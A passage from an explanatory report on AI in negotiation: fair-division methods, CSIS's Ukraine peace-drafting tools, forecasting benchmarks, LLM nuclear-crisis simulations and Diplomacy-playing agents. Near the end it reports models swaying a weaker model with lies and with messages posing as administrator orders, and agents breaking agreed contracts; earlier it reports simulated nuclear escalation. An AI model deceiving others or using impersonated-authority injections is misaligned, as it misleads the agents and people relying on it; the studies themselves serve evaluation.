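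The model also covered only one part of a much larger bargain. According to Kikugawa, the United States had originally wanted a narrow conference on navigation and the breadth of territorial seas. It accepted a broad one because it expected to win freedom of movement for its ships in return for concessions on mining. A model of mining alone could not estimate how many concessions free passage through the Strait of Gibraltar was worth.

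A new agreement in 1994 ended production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, both of which had served developing countries. It also replaced the detailed payment terms with principles, which the International Seabed Authority's workshop summary *DSM* (2017) lists, including that the system should be fair and that its rates should be in the range that mines on land pay. The authority later hired MIT to build a new model, and MIT's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) compares ways of charging the companies. In slides on the model, MIT asks what would make the sharing of revenue fair. The model can calculate who gets what under each scheme, but the member states still have to decide which result is fair.

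### Dividing the issues by points

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor developed Adjusted Winner, a method that includes a definition of fairness. Unlike the mining model, it requires information about how much each party cares about each issue. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* explains that each party begins by distributing 100 points across the issues according to how much it values getting its way on each.

Suppose A and B disagree about sovereignty over a territory, security arrangements and money.

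| Issue | A's points | B's points | First allocation | Final allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | 50 | 30 | A | A |
| Security | 30 | 20 | A | 40% to A, 60% to B |
| Money | 20 | 50 | B | B |
| Score | | | A 80, B 50 | A 62, B 62 |

Each issue goes first to the party that put more points on it. That leaves A ahead by 80 to 50, so A has to give something up. It gives up part of the issue it won with the smallest ratio of its points to B's. The ratio is 30 to 20, or 1.5, for security and 50 to 30, or about 1.67, for sovereignty, so A gives up part of security. When A passes 60 per cent of security to B, A loses 18 points, B gains 12, and both end up with 62. If A had given up part of sovereignty instead, both would have ended up with 61.25.

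Brams and Togman (1996), in *Camp David: Was the Agreement Fair?*, list three properties of such a result. Both parties get the same number of points. Neither envies the other, since each gets at least 50 of its own points (A would score only 38 with B's share). No other settlement is better for both. But the calculation assumes that security can be divided 60 to 40. If the issue consisted of ten equally important border zones, B could set the rules in six. A single question, such as whether A may keep nuclear weapons, would be much harder to divide.

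All this depends on both sides reporting their points honestly. Suppose A knows B's points and reports 31 for sovereignty, 21 for security and 48 for money. A still wins the first two issues, though narrowly, and now appears to have 52 points against B's 50. The method therefore moves only about 3 per cent of sovereignty from A to B. By their true values, A ends up with about 78 points and B with about 51. B's honesty has protected its minimum of 50 points, but A has taken nearly all of the gain.

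B can try the same trick. If A reports honestly and B reports 49 for sovereignty, 29 for security and 22 for money, B gets almost 68 points and A about 51. But if both send in their false reports, each expecting the other to be honest, the method gives sovereignty to B and money to A, and splits security 60 to 40 in A's favour. Each side then gets 38 points by its true values, less than the 50 it would get from splitting every issue evenly. The computer, using the false reports, would show a fair result of about 61 points each.

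*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015) finds that when parties act strategically, there may be no pair of reports in which neither party could gain by changing its own, but there are always pairs in which neither could gain more than a tiny amount. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, no known procedure for fair division is efficient, free of envy and equal in its scores while also making people tell the truth. Rivals who know little about each other's priorities will find it harder to gain by lying, and a lie based on a wrong guess can backfire. In a long dispute, however, each side usually knows quite a lot about the other.

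Scholars have mostly applied the method to international disputes as outsiders. Brams and Togman used the Camp David talks of 1978 to illustrate how Egypt and Israel could have reached a settlement with it. Neither government had distributed any points, so scholars have to infer them from the historical record, already knowing the outcome. If the inferred points are about right, such a study can show that a fair settlement was available, but not that Anwar Sadat and Menachem Begin would have revealed their priorities to a computer or accepted its answer.

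Small errors in the points can also change the result a great deal. If an outsider in the example above assigns A 40 points for sovereignty and 40 for security, rather than 50 and 30, the method gives A all of security and B 43 per cent of sovereignty. This ten-point error changes which issue the parties must divide, and many governments would refuse to share sovereignty at all.

David Denoon and Brams applied Adjusted Winner in 1997 to the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim. The method divides things between two parties, so they treated the Southeast Asian claimants as a single party opposite China. But those claimants also disagree with each other and would have had to negotiate again over their share. Each would want to know the result of that second negotiation before agreeing to a division with China.

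### Draft treaties for Ukraine

Language models can work from the texts that governments and commentators produce, so nobody has to fill in a table of points first. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tried this in February 2025, when talks to end the war in Ukraine were beginning. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, by Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen, describes the experiment.

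The researchers used *retrieval-augmented generation*, a method in which a language model answers from passages retrieved from a chosen set of documents. In a typical version, software cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and gives them to the model with the question. Having relevant text to draw on makes the model less likely to invent things. The method does not retrain the model, although CSIS's later articles loosely describe a model as "trained" on peace negotiations.

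CSIS used Donovan, a platform made by Scale AI, and gave it the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, compiled by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. It also gave Donovan 79 articles from major news outlets about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine, which CSIS had gathered with Ukrainian researchers. CSIS's *Futures Lab* page lists Scale AI as a sponsor, though the report says that no direct sponsorship contributed to it.

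The researchers asked their questions in a deliberate order:

1. What do the 333 agreements have in common?
2. What are the main points of the 79 articles?
3. What could prevent a deal, including groups that might sabotage one?
4. What would three different peace agreements look like?

The researchers asked about obstacles before requesting drafts, partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports one's expectations. The model's early answers were sensible but familiar, covering security guarantees, monitoring, territory, sanctions and Ukraine's relationship with NATO. CSIS notes that these themes match the academic literature on how wars end. The match is weak evidence of insight, because the researchers had used that literature to design the exercise and the model had probably been trained on much of it.

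One of the model's early answers, that peace agreements had increasingly emphasised human rights, also needed correcting. CSIS points out that mediators have become more pessimistic about such provisions since 2010. A search tool that fetches a selection of passages works well for finding how one treaty handled prisoners, but it is much less suited to measuring a trend across hundreds of treaties. Coding and counting every agreement is a better way to measure the trend.

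The collection is a doubtful guide to Ukraine. Most armed conflicts since 1989 have taken place within states, so the collection probably contains few close parallels to a war between a nuclear power and its neighbour. It also contains only signed agreements. If failed talks discussed monitoring just as often, the frequency of monitoring in signed agreements would not indicate whether it helps parties reach agreement.

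The three drafts differed as follows.

| Draft | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Minimalist | Immediate ceasefire; Russian forces withdraw from Ukraine; no security guarantees, no settlement of territorial claims and no international monitoring |
| Moderate | Ceasefire and withdrawal; buffer zone with international monitoring; non-aggression pact; Ukraine becomes neutral and regains some but not all of its land |
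| Comprehensive | Russia leaves all disputed territory and recognises Ukraine's sovereignty over it; provisions on war crimes; the two countries sign a mutual defence pact |

The minimalist draft is short, but it asks Russia to give up everything it has taken and offers it nothing in return, not even a promise that Ukraine will stay out of NATO. Russia would be unlikely to sign it. The model seems to have varied the number of provisions, whereas a negotiator would have wanted it to vary how much each side gives up. The moderate draft contains an exchange, but its terms conflict because Russian troops would leave Ukrainian territory, yet Ukraine would not recover all its land. CSIS acknowledges that the first outputs handled territory inconsistently and that the researchers had to adjust the prompts.

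The defence pact in the comprehensive draft would require Ukraine to fight alongside the country that invaded it. CSIS calls this problematic from the Ukrainian and Western point of view. The idea may have come from agreements that ended civil wars, where former enemies often have to build a common army. The pact shows that a new option is not necessarily useful. A person can easily reject this one, but might miss the flaws in a bad verification clause.

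The researchers then asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests. The model dropped the defence pact and kept Russian withdrawal and accountability for war crimes. Ukraine would remain "nonaligned" but could join NATO later, and CSIS says it is unclear how these two provisions fit together. The ambiguity seems accidental, though a human drafter might use it deliberately so that each side could claim success. It concerns one of the questions that most divide the parties.

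Asking the model to draft what Ukraine would like also turned it into a tool for advising one side, and its draft is not evidence of what Russia would accept. CSIS recommends prompts that keep the results in line with Ukraine's core interests and avoid assumptions that favour Russia, which is reasonable for a Western government preparing its own position. A neutral mediator would need different instructions, and Russia would have no reason to trust a model given the CSIS prompts.

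CSIS acknowledges other limits. A system built on past agreements needs constant updates to keep up with changes in American, European or Ukrainian politics. The drafts include too little about how monitoring and verification would work. Models also fail to account for the emotions and personalities of leaders. CSIS therefore wants diplomats and military experts to check every scenario, and suggests using the tool to brainstorm, compare past conflicts and anticipate counteroffers. A few bad drafts do little harm in those uses, and producing three drafts in an afternoon may well give a team useful material to debate.

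### Scoring a peace agreement

The same laboratory also built a tool that is closer to theoretical bargaining models. In the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, a user assembles a treaty from 20 items on territory, security, the economy and justice, and the simulator shows how Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would react. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* explains that these reactions are based on a survey of policy specialists and people close to the negotiations. CSIS used the survey to give each item two scores from 0 to 10 for each party. *Satisfaction* measures how well the item serves the party's interests, and *negotiability* measures how willing the party is to compromise on it. CSIS used a statistical method to allow for disagreement among the experts. Each party also has a minimum level of satisfaction, which serves as its reservation value. Below that level, it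 would probably abandon the talks.

A user can include or leave out each of twenty items, which allows over a million possible drafts. Some contradict themselves, since one item grants Ukraine NATO membership and another has it give up that ambition. A button highlights changes that could raise the scores of dissatisfied parties. The tool could therefore help someone find a combination that nobody had proposed. It also makes a user who favours one provision look at its effect on all four parties.

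However, the simulator can only combine the 20 items on its list. CSIS drew these from peace proposals published since January 2024, using AI to help analyse the texts. Two items leave Russia in control of occupied land, and a third would have other countries recognise that land as Russian. None calls for Russia to withdraw from Ukraine, although every draft in the CSIS report began with withdrawal. Users can reach very different conclusions about what is possible depending on which tool they use. The simulator also cannot propose changing the list of issues, which is how the test ban negotiators succeeded in 1963.

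An overall score can also hide a provision that one party would not accept. Suppose the score were a simple average, and Ukraine rated nine items at 7 and one at 0. The draft would still score 6.3, even if Ukraine would walk out over the tenth item. The simulator reduces this danger by marking each party's support or opposition beside every item, so a careful user would notice the problem. The scores are still estimates by outsiders. Surveying more Western experts would give a more precise measure of their views on what the Kremlin wants, but those views may be wrong.

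CSIS later put the survey questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, for *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?*, published in October 2025. Researchers told the model to play the national leaders, asked each question 1,000 times and averaged the answers. The model's answers matched the experts' view that NATO membership was ruled out for the time being and that Ukraine could not accept legal recognition of Russia's conquests. But they portrayed Moscow as much less flexible than the experts did about Ukraine rebuilding its arms industry.

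Asking 1,000 times removes the random variation in one model's answers, but any bias remains. The source of that bias can also be hard to find. Jensen told WBGO (2025) that it is very difficult to know why a model arrives at a particular result. His laboratory has a separate benchmark for models' leanings in foreign policy. Agreement between the model and the experts is not independent confirmation, because the model worked largely from news articles that reflect what experts and officials say in public. Where the two disagree, the results do not show which is right about Moscow.

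In November 2025 the laboratory compared its survey with President Trump's peace plan. CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* found that experts saw most promise in practical economic provisions, such as using Ukraine's pipelines to carry Russian gas to Europe. They considered a cap on the size of the Ukrainian army a nonstarter and put Ukrainian satisfaction with it close to zero. The language model's scores largely matched the experts' on where the plan would fail, but they were less favourable to sanctions relief and indicated more room for bargaining over NATO. Negotiators can use the scores to identify the clauses most likely to make a proposal fail, but the scores are only forecasts of the parties' reactions by outside experts and a model.

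The same article attributes the failure of peace deals to commitment problems, which the simulator handles poorly. A satisfaction score measures how much a party likes the terms on paper. Ukraine might rate a ceasefire line as tolerable and still refuse to sign because it expects Russia to cross the line in three years. The list of items includes peacekeepers and defence agreements, but their value depends on whether foreign governments would send troops, which the score doesn't measure.

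CSIS's account of the simulator's method does not mention any test against past negotiations. Researchers could run one by asking experts to score the issues in completed talks, using only what people knew at the time, and then checking whether the parties signed packages above the predicted minimums and rejected those below them. Language models would be harder to test because their training data may include the outcomes. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, who worried about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The paper calls for evaluations designed for mediation and recommends that mediators begin with a narrow pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios.

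## Tests of AI as a strategic analyst

Forecasts are easier to check than draft treaties, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. Researchers can therefore measure quite precisely how well AI systems forecast ordinary events. It is much harder to measure how well they predict what a hostile government will do in a crisis. Crises are rare, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

### How good the forecasts are

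The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival will accept a proposal on inspections at 80 per cent. The analyst scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the rival accepts, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if the rival refuses. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything gets 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. An analyst who believes the chance is 80 per cent can expect to score 0.16 by reporting that figure and 0.20 by claiming certainty.

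It takes many forecasts to judge an analyst, because a worse analyst can score better on any single one. In an earlier example, state A had a 0.6 chance of winning a war. If A fights and wins, an analyst who wrongly put that chance at 0.8 scores 0.04, while one who correctly put it at 0.6 scores 0.16 (lower is better). The wrong analyst would score better in 60 per cent of such wars.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) lists scores published in 2024 on ForecastBench, a large set of questions about real events. Lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, scored 0.096, and the general public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecasts. The unaided model therefore scored 0.04 worse than the superforecasters. A forecaster who missed the true probability by 20 percentage points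 on every question would do worse by the same amount than one who always gave the true probability. In the earlier bargaining example, an error of that size on one side helped to rule out a deal.

AI systems have apparently improved a lot since then. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that its developers call indistinguishable from superforecasters on tests that included a set of 498 ForecastBench questions. Forethought's *Design sketches* (February 2026), an article on tools for "strategic awareness", called current systems "comparable to strong human performers". Both claims are plausible, but the developers were assessing their own product, and Forethought wants people to build such tools. A test with a few hundred questions could also miss a modest difference between AI systems and superforecasters.

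Even a system that matched the superforecasters on average might do badly on the questions that matter to a negotiator. A rival's reservation value is secret, and the rival may change its behaviour if it learns what others expect. Forethought concedes that past frequencies help least on some of the most important questions, and notes that language models often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training.

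### Forecasts and scenarios on demand

Forethought proposes making good forecasts as easy to get as search results. A user would ask a loose question, and the system would turn it into several precise ones, look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent information and return probabilities with an explanation. For example, "Will they compromise on inspections?" might become "Will their government sign a text that allows at least five inspections a year before 1 June?" Making the question precise would be useful even if the probabilities were mediocre, because officials who disagree about the loose question may find they had different events in mind.

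A second tool would explore what might happen after a decision. The user describes a situation and a proposed action, language models play the governments and other actors, and a "game master" system decides the results of their choices. The tool runs the scenario hundreds of times and reports common turning points. A third tool would use public information to explain a government's actions, listing the government's likely incentives and the evidence for each explanation. Forethought admits that the third tool would be most valuable where the relevant facts are secret, and that it would give governments another reason to be selective about what they reveal.

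The scenario tool would be much harder to check than the forecasting tool. Nobody can score a story about 2030 until 2030, and a convincing story may still be unlikely. Any bias in the game master would also affect every run. Forethought suggests trying the method on past events, using models whose training data end before the events began. That would be a real test, but it would require older or specially trained models.

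Forethought expects the tools to do the most good if many people can use them. Fearon's model implies that a better forecast can prevent a deal between rivals if only one side has it.

### Early crisis simulations

Several research groups have already had language models play governments in a crisis, much as they would in the scenario tool. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5, as game master, then summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

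The researchers gave each action a score for *escalation*, meaning a move that raises the level of threat or force. De-escalation scored −2, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. Five non-violent escalations counted as much as one nuclear escalation, which is debatable, but they also report results under two other weightings.

Average scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model in every situation, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, with its score rising from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral situation. Rivera and colleagues report this as an increase of 256 per cent, but it is 156 per cent. Individual runs also contained sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, even when nobody had attacked anyone.

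The models differed most in their use of nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear action in any of their 30 runs, while GPT-3.5 averaged about one per run. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm averaged about 20 per run. It once explained a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Companies don't normally sell models in that state, but the result suggests that the finished models' restraint comes largely from training that a user may be able to undo.

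Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis between American warships and Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised the US president twice, first on rules for using force and then on how to respond after an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams in separate games, 80 for each configuration.

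GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. With only 48 human teams, however, the study could have missed real differences. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts in some choices and settings but not in others, a qualification that later work sometimes omits.

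Lamparth and colleagues also described all the members of some simulated teams as "strict pacifists" and all the members of others as "aggressive sociopaths", but this made no statistically significant difference to what the teams did. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when told to. This lack of variation is a more serious failure for predicting a rival than a consistent bias towards force, which an analyst could correct for. A model that gives pacifists and sociopaths the same strategy can't help a government work out which kind of opponent it faces.

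The three models also responded differently to the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding these priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. It may have given the first priority so much weight that it neglected the third, but the experiment can't confirm this.

### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

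The models in those two studies are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a longer contest between two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn had four steps:

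1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions together and shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further. Occasionally it replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident, and told only the side responsible.

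The models had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the options but not their numerical values, which went up to 1,000. A side won outright if it got far enough ahead in territory.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
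| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win figures exclude games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when a deadline was added. It was cautious and lost every game against another model without a deadline, but with one it reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time and won most of its games. Payne acknowledges that each deadline came with its own scenario, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other details in the scenario.

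Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of 21. That figure covers every action with a value of 450 or more, including the threat of a strategic strike, which has a value of 850. A side that jumped straight to such a threat would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons without firing any. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the program then escalated by adding an accident. Payne is also slightly inconsistent about the share of games that ended in outright victory, giving it as 86 per cent in one place and 19 of 21, or about 90 per cent, in another.

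No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, in about 7 per cent of cases. Opponents responded to nuclear threats and strikes by de-escalating only a quarter of the time.

The rules explain at least part of the models' refusal to concede. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, so a model that conceded anything would normally fall further behind. One side's gain was always the other's loss, there were no issues to trade, and the models could exchange declarations but could not sign an agreement. Real leaders in a nuclear crisis share an overwhelming interest in surviving it, which helped Kennedy and Khrushchev reach a deal over Cuba in 1962. The refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would behave in talks where they could get something in return for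 concessions.

The models' predictions are more relevant to an analyst's work. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next action missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers the models generally accurate, but on his scale a major conventional operation has a value of 80 and nuclear signalling starts at 125, so an 85-point error can mean mistaking one for the other.

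The worst errors came under deadlines. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won outright. Claude had plenty of evidence about how GPT-5.2 behaved with time to spare, but it was a poor guide to how GPT-5.2 would behave when about to lose. Human analysts make the same mistake, and a state that consults a model in a crisis will often be asking about a rival under pressure that the rival has never faced before.

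*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which CSIS and Scale AI published in August, used a very different test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers then varied which country was making the decision and added sentences to some versions to raise the pressure, which produced 9,514 questions. Eight models each answered every question five times by choosing from a fixed list of responses, for a total of 380,560 answers.

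In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but only 1.9 per cent of the time, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

These results appear to show much less escalation than Payne's, but they don't refute his. Payne counted whole games, each with many chances to escalate, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model that chose a nuclear option in 10 per cent of its turns would, if the turns were independent, do so at least once in about 88 per cent of 20-turn games. The benchmark also gave no reward for escalating. Its results suggest that Payne's contest shows how far models can go in a long struggle that rewards aggression,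 rather than what they would usually recommend to someone asking for advice.

The models were also inconsistent, making the same choice in all five attempts at a crisis question only 43 per cent of the time. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options on each attempt and used a setting that lets models vary their answers. Still, an official who asked only once would often get a recommendation that the same model would have changed if asked again.

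### Advice that depends on the country and the language

The same two organisations had published a broader test the year before. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) put 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances to seven models from 2024. Filling in different countries turned the scenarios into 66,473 questions. The models differed significantly only on escalation, where Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force much more readily than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

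The models' advice also varied with the country asking for it. When the choice was between force and no force, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. The scenarios differed between countries, but the results barely changed when the researchers kept only those that all five shared.

Advice that varies by country isn't necessarily wrong, because countries differ in their military strength and alliances. The benchmark has no correct answers, and Jensen and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from the training data. The later nuclear benchmark also found that the models' choices depended on the country, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. When asked what North Korea *should* do, a model trained on years of articles about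 North Korean threats may instead predict what North Korea would do, which would be reasonable as analysis but dangerous as advice.

How the options were presented also had a large effect. In the 2025 test, some models shifted towards threatening force when that was added as a middle option. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force quite often when given two options, but preferred the threat when given three. A civil servant who prepares a list of options for a minister influences the decision in the same way.

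The 2025 test was entirely in English, and other research shows that the language of a question can change the answer. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) gives the example of a territory claimed by both Spain and Morocco, which a language model assigned to Spain when asked in Spanish or English and to Morocco when asked in Arabic. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that language can also change how models assess the war in Ukraine, even if nobody tells them to take a national point of view. He suggests that propaganda may be one cause, because rival accounts of a war spread in different languages and become part of the text that AI companies use to train models.

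*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compared models' recommendations across languages in a game between two fictional countries, one of which had nuclear weapons and could win at once by using them. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The game left out retaliation and world opinion, so how often models recommended a strike is weak evidence about real crises. The difference between languages is more informative because only the language varied.

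This could undermine one of the main hopes for AI analysts, that rivals might come to share a more accurate view of their situation. Suppose officials in Moscow and Kyiv ask the same model about the war, each in their own language, and the answers lean towards the accounts common in each language. Both governments would think they had consulted a neutral source, and their estimates might move further apart. Asking in several languages and comparing the answers would reveal the problem, but not which answer was right.

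### Choosing a model for a ministry

The most obvious objection to the crisis simulations is that they are artificial. The models play invented leaders in invented crises, and a small change to the prompt can alter the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Rivera and colleagues accept that the details of their prompts probably affected their results and that they tested this only to a limited extent.

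They reply that a government would also have to give a model goals and historical background in a prompt. This is a good answer to the objection that sensitivity to prompts makes the experiments irrelevant. If one extra sentence about national survival can change a recommendation, so can the official who writes the briefing, perhaps without noticing. In the nuclear benchmark, such sentences made three of the eight models more likely to choose nuclear options.

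The reply does not justify applying the exact numbers to real advice, however. No ministry would tell a model that territory automatically goes to whichever side escalates more, so Payne's 95 per cent is not an estimate of how often real advice would lead to nuclear use. This does not show that the models are safe in practice, because a real briefing might contain something the researchers never tried. The experiments establish that models differ from each other and that their advice can change for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. These findings recur across studies with quite different designs.

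A ministry therefore can't rely on a general ranking of models. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on crisis escalation, 10 did on arms control and none did on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. A delegation preparing for arms control talks would learn little from how a model behaves in a simulated war. The ministry would have to test each model on the kinds of question its staff work on, in every language they use, and repeat the test after every update. It should also swap the names of the countries, reorder the options and ask each question several times. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, a person who asks only once has an 80 per cent chance of missing it.

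The most restrained model may not be the best choice either. GPT-5.2 was the most cautious player in Payne's games without deadlines, and on average it also predicted that its opponents would be more restrained than they were. A ministry that chose a model for its peaceful recommendations might get one that failed to predict an attack. It makes more sense to test a model's recommendations and the accuracy of its predictions separately.

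A foreign ministry can use ordinary negotiations to test how well a model predicts a particular rival. Before each session, it could collect forecasts from the model and its own diplomats of the probability that the other side will accept each clause, raise a new demand or walk out, and afterwards calculate Brier scores for both. A long negotiation might produce several hundred forecasts, which would show whether the model's forecasts added information the diplomats didn't have. A good record in routine sessions would be limited evidence of how the model would perform in a crisis.

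## Games and tournaments between AI negotiators

Researchers can run many thousands of negotiations between AI agents, whereas a ministry that tests a model on its own talks may collect a few hundred forecasts in a year. Because the researchers write the rules, they know what each deal is worth to each side, so they can measure how much of the available value the agents found and who got it. They can also replay the same talks with one thing changed, which is impossible with real treaty talks. Unlike the models in Payne's nuclear contest, which had no way to sign an agreement, the agents in the games below can make deals, and some of the games enforce them.

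### Talk and tactics in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has long been a favourite test of AI negotiators. Seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers and fight over 34 supply centres. Whoever controls a majority wins. Players talk in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. They can promise anything and are free to break their promises. A lone unit can rarely push out another, so players need help from rivals they will later have to beat.

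Meta's Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing system released in 2022, combined a planning program with a language model. The planning program predicted what the other players would do, partly from their messages, and chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to. The language model, trained on conversations from human games, then wrote messages to fit that plan, and filters discarded those that made no sense or revealed too much. The model was small by today's standards, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In 40 anonymous games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

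That record doesn't establish that Cicero communicated well. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication. The same problem arises in any game that mixes bargaining with other skills, because the final score doesn't separate them.

Kramár and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, separated the effect of negotiation from that of playing strategy. All their agents used the same trained strategy and chose moves by the same method, but only some could negotiate. These agents offered each other contracts about the moves each would make, rather than chatting. They won up to 2.49 times as often as the others under one set of bargaining rules, and up to 1.56 times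 as often under another.

The contracts in that comparison were binding. When the researchers added agents that could agree to a contract and then break it, these agents gained at the expense of the honest ones. Their advantage shrank greatly once the honest agents began to punish them in later moves, and agents then kept most contracts. Such punishment works only while the victim can still hurt the agent that cheated, so it would do little to restrain a rising power like the one in Fearon's model.

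Cicero and Kramár's agents both needed special training to play Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues wrote software that turns the board into text so that ordinary language models can play. Each model they ranked played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models scored better on average, although the margins of error overlapped. The two best were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2. When players could not talk, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 on a scale that rewards survival, territory and early victory. When they could talk, the gap fell to 0.65, too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their land. This is plausible, but finding a significant gap in only one of the two sets of games does not prove that talking narrowed it.

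Instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, stayed put in 58.9 per cent of its orders, but more aggressive prompts cut that share to 24.1 per cent. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from winning three games in ten to nine. A model may seem a timid negotiator only because of its instructions, which is a reason to distrust any ranking based on a single prompt.

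### Strong models against weak ones

Rival states will not always have equally good systems. Duffy and colleagues tested what a persuasive model can do to a weaker one in a game where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. A model played Turkey through a single phase of talks, and Mistral-Small played all the other powers. They tested six approaches, running each 20 times.

Lies and sincere apologies improved Mistral-Small's attitude to Turkey far more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive. GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success with arguments of any kind, but it could succeed with messages that posed as orders from the system's administrator. Such messages worked about as often as the best of the other approaches and shifted attitudes more than twice as far.

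Mistral-Small had no instructions to resist such tricks, so a state that prepared its delegate to resist them would presumably do better. The test also recorded only how Mistral-Small classified Turkey after the talks, and a power that calls Turkey a friend may still attack it next turn. The result is still a warning to a government that relies on a cheap delegate, because honest reasoning was among the least effective approaches and a stronger rival would have little reason to use it.

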